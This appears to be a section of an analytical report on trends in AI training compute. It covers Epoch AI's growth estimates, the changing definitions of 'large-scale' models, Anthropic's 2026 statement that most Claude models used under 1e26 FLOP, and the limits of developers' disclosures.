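Similar limits may matter more in future. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in computing power would soon slow. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. It expected training compute to keep growing 5x a year for one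 or two more years, because companies could still devote a larger share of their chips to training.

Training runs may also stop getting longer. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 if run lengths stop increasing. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once. A slowdown would affect the largest models first and might well narrow their lead over the rest, as in the 2022 fits, even if there were no separate classes of project.

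### How did the meaning of "large-scale" change?

Epoch AI has switched from Z-values to the ten largest models, and it uses "large-scale" for any model trained with more than 1e23 FLOP. As a result, the same model can now count as large under one definition but not another. In this table, the answers for GPT-4 and Apertus under the 2022 rule are estimates made by extending the 2022 trend for all models.

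| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Large-scale by the 2022 rule | Among the ten largest at release | Above 1e23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | 3.8e20 | barely | yes | no |
| GNMT, production model, 2016 | 6.9e21 | yes | yes | no |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 3.4e23 | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2e25 | yes | yes | yes |
| Apertus, 2025 | 6e24 | no | no | yes |

The fixed threshold is useful in laws because developers can check it before training. The European Union's AI Act uses 1e25 FLOP in this way. But exceeding a fixed threshold becomes less unusual every year as training compute grows. The 2022 fit for all milestone models ended at 5e22 FLOP, and at about 4x growth a year, the average would have passed 1e23 within months. GPT-4 was the first model above 1e25. During 2024, developers announced about two such models a month, according to Epoch AI.

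A reported steep rise in the number of large-scale models can therefore depend on the definition used. The count under the fixed threshold rises whenever computing gets cheaper, while roughly a fifth to a quarter of notable models would qualify under the 2022 rule in any year if the shape of the distribution stayed the same.

### What do the 2026 data show?

Grok 4's training run is still the largest known. Epoch AI listed it as the largest in a September 2026 summary, more than a year after the model's release, and estimated that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. If the record had grown 4x to 5x a year since Grok 4, it would be between 3e27 and 5e27 FLOP in December 2026. Either companies have trained larger models without disclosing their size, or the record has stopped rising for a while, as it did after AlphaGo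 Zero.

Anthropic has provided some evidence that frontier models do not need record amounts of training compute. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 1e26 FLOP, some of them considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish thought that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

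The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's top models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could still have used more than 1e26 FLOP. The original post also reports a clarification that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training on text. This makes it more complete than many older figures, and the difference matters more as companies put more compute into reinforcement learning.

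Meanwhile, Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. At GPT-4's cost per operation, a run of 1e26 FLOP would cost about $200 million, or half a percent of a year's spending at the third-quarter rate. Newer chips would lower that cost. The rest of the spending goes on experiments, running models for customers and other training.

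The 2022 paper treated the compute used in a final training run as a sign of how much a company was willing to spend on a flagship project. That assumption was sensible for AlphaGo Zero, but it is a poor one for a company that can multiply its computing budget while keeping most of its published models below a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

Comparing the training compute of the largest notable model with that of a typical one would show whether the gap of 2016 to 2022 has kept closing. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for 2026, but the 2022 fit for all models allows a rough estimate. By that fit, AlphaGo Zero used about 3,000 times as much compute as the average milestone model of October 2017, and Megatron-Turing NLG used about 40 times as much as the average in October 2021. If the average then grew 4.1x to 4.4x a year, Grok 4 used 65 to 80 times as much as the average notable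 model of July 2025.

The lead of the largest models shrank a great deal between 2017 and 2021 but apparently not afterwards, so the two trend lines no longer seem to be converging as predicted. The estimate for 2025 is weak because it extends an average that Epoch AI measured in a smaller dataset with somewhat different inclusion rules.

### How much do developers disclose?

No one seems to have counted how many developers publish their training compute, but the gaps in Epoch AI's studies give a rough idea. Its study of how long training runs last covered language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest models of any kind at the time, and it had training time estimates for 38 of them. Its breakdown of frontier growth had hardware utilisation figures for only 22 models.

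When a developer publishes too little about a model's training, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the compute from the model's performance. To find models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for models with benchmark scores at least as high as the lowest score of three models known to exceed that level: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. It then estimated the compute of the models it found, in several cases without enough information to calculate it directly.

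Estimating training compute from a model's performance is reasonable as long as similar scores require similar compute. When algorithms improve, a newer model can reach the same score with fewer operations, so the estimate is too high. The error McCandlish described was also an overestimate. Such errors are a particular problem when studying separate classes of model, because a group of models that perform well could be mistaken for a group of very large training runs.

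Companies have recently begun to publish another measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's figures in response to a similar release from OpenAI, and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute, better data or better algorithms can each lower loss, so loss figures can't replace the missing data on training compute.

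### Can the old classification still be applied?

Researchers can still calculate Z-values for new models, as Epoch AI did for its 2024 analysis. But the labels would mean less than they did in 2022, partly because of errors in the compute figures. Epoch AI expects its "Likely" records to be within a factor of 10 of the true values. If the training compute of notable models still has a standard deviation of about 1.3 orders of magnitude, a tenfold error moves a model by about 0.77 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the average to the threshold of 0.76.

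Data on smaller models have also become less complete. Epoch AI's projections count only notable models with known or estimated compute. It estimates that at thresholds well below the frontier, such as 1e23 FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times the projected number. Adding the missing models would change many Z-values.

The rule can also classify prominent models in ways that few readers in 2022 would have expected. Extending the 2022 fit puts the average notable model of December 2026 between 2e25 and 5e25 FLOP. A model would then need roughly 2e26 to 5e26 FLOP to count as large-scale, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be regular-scale. That might correctly describe their training compute.

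Researchers could still use the rule on the years up to about 2022, when many developers published enough information to calculate compute. If they fixed the starting date, entry criteria and compute figures, they could at least settle which systems belonged to the original group. For later years, they would first need direct compute figures from the main developers. McCandlish acknowledged that releasing even an upper limit on compute had a competitive downside for Anthropic.
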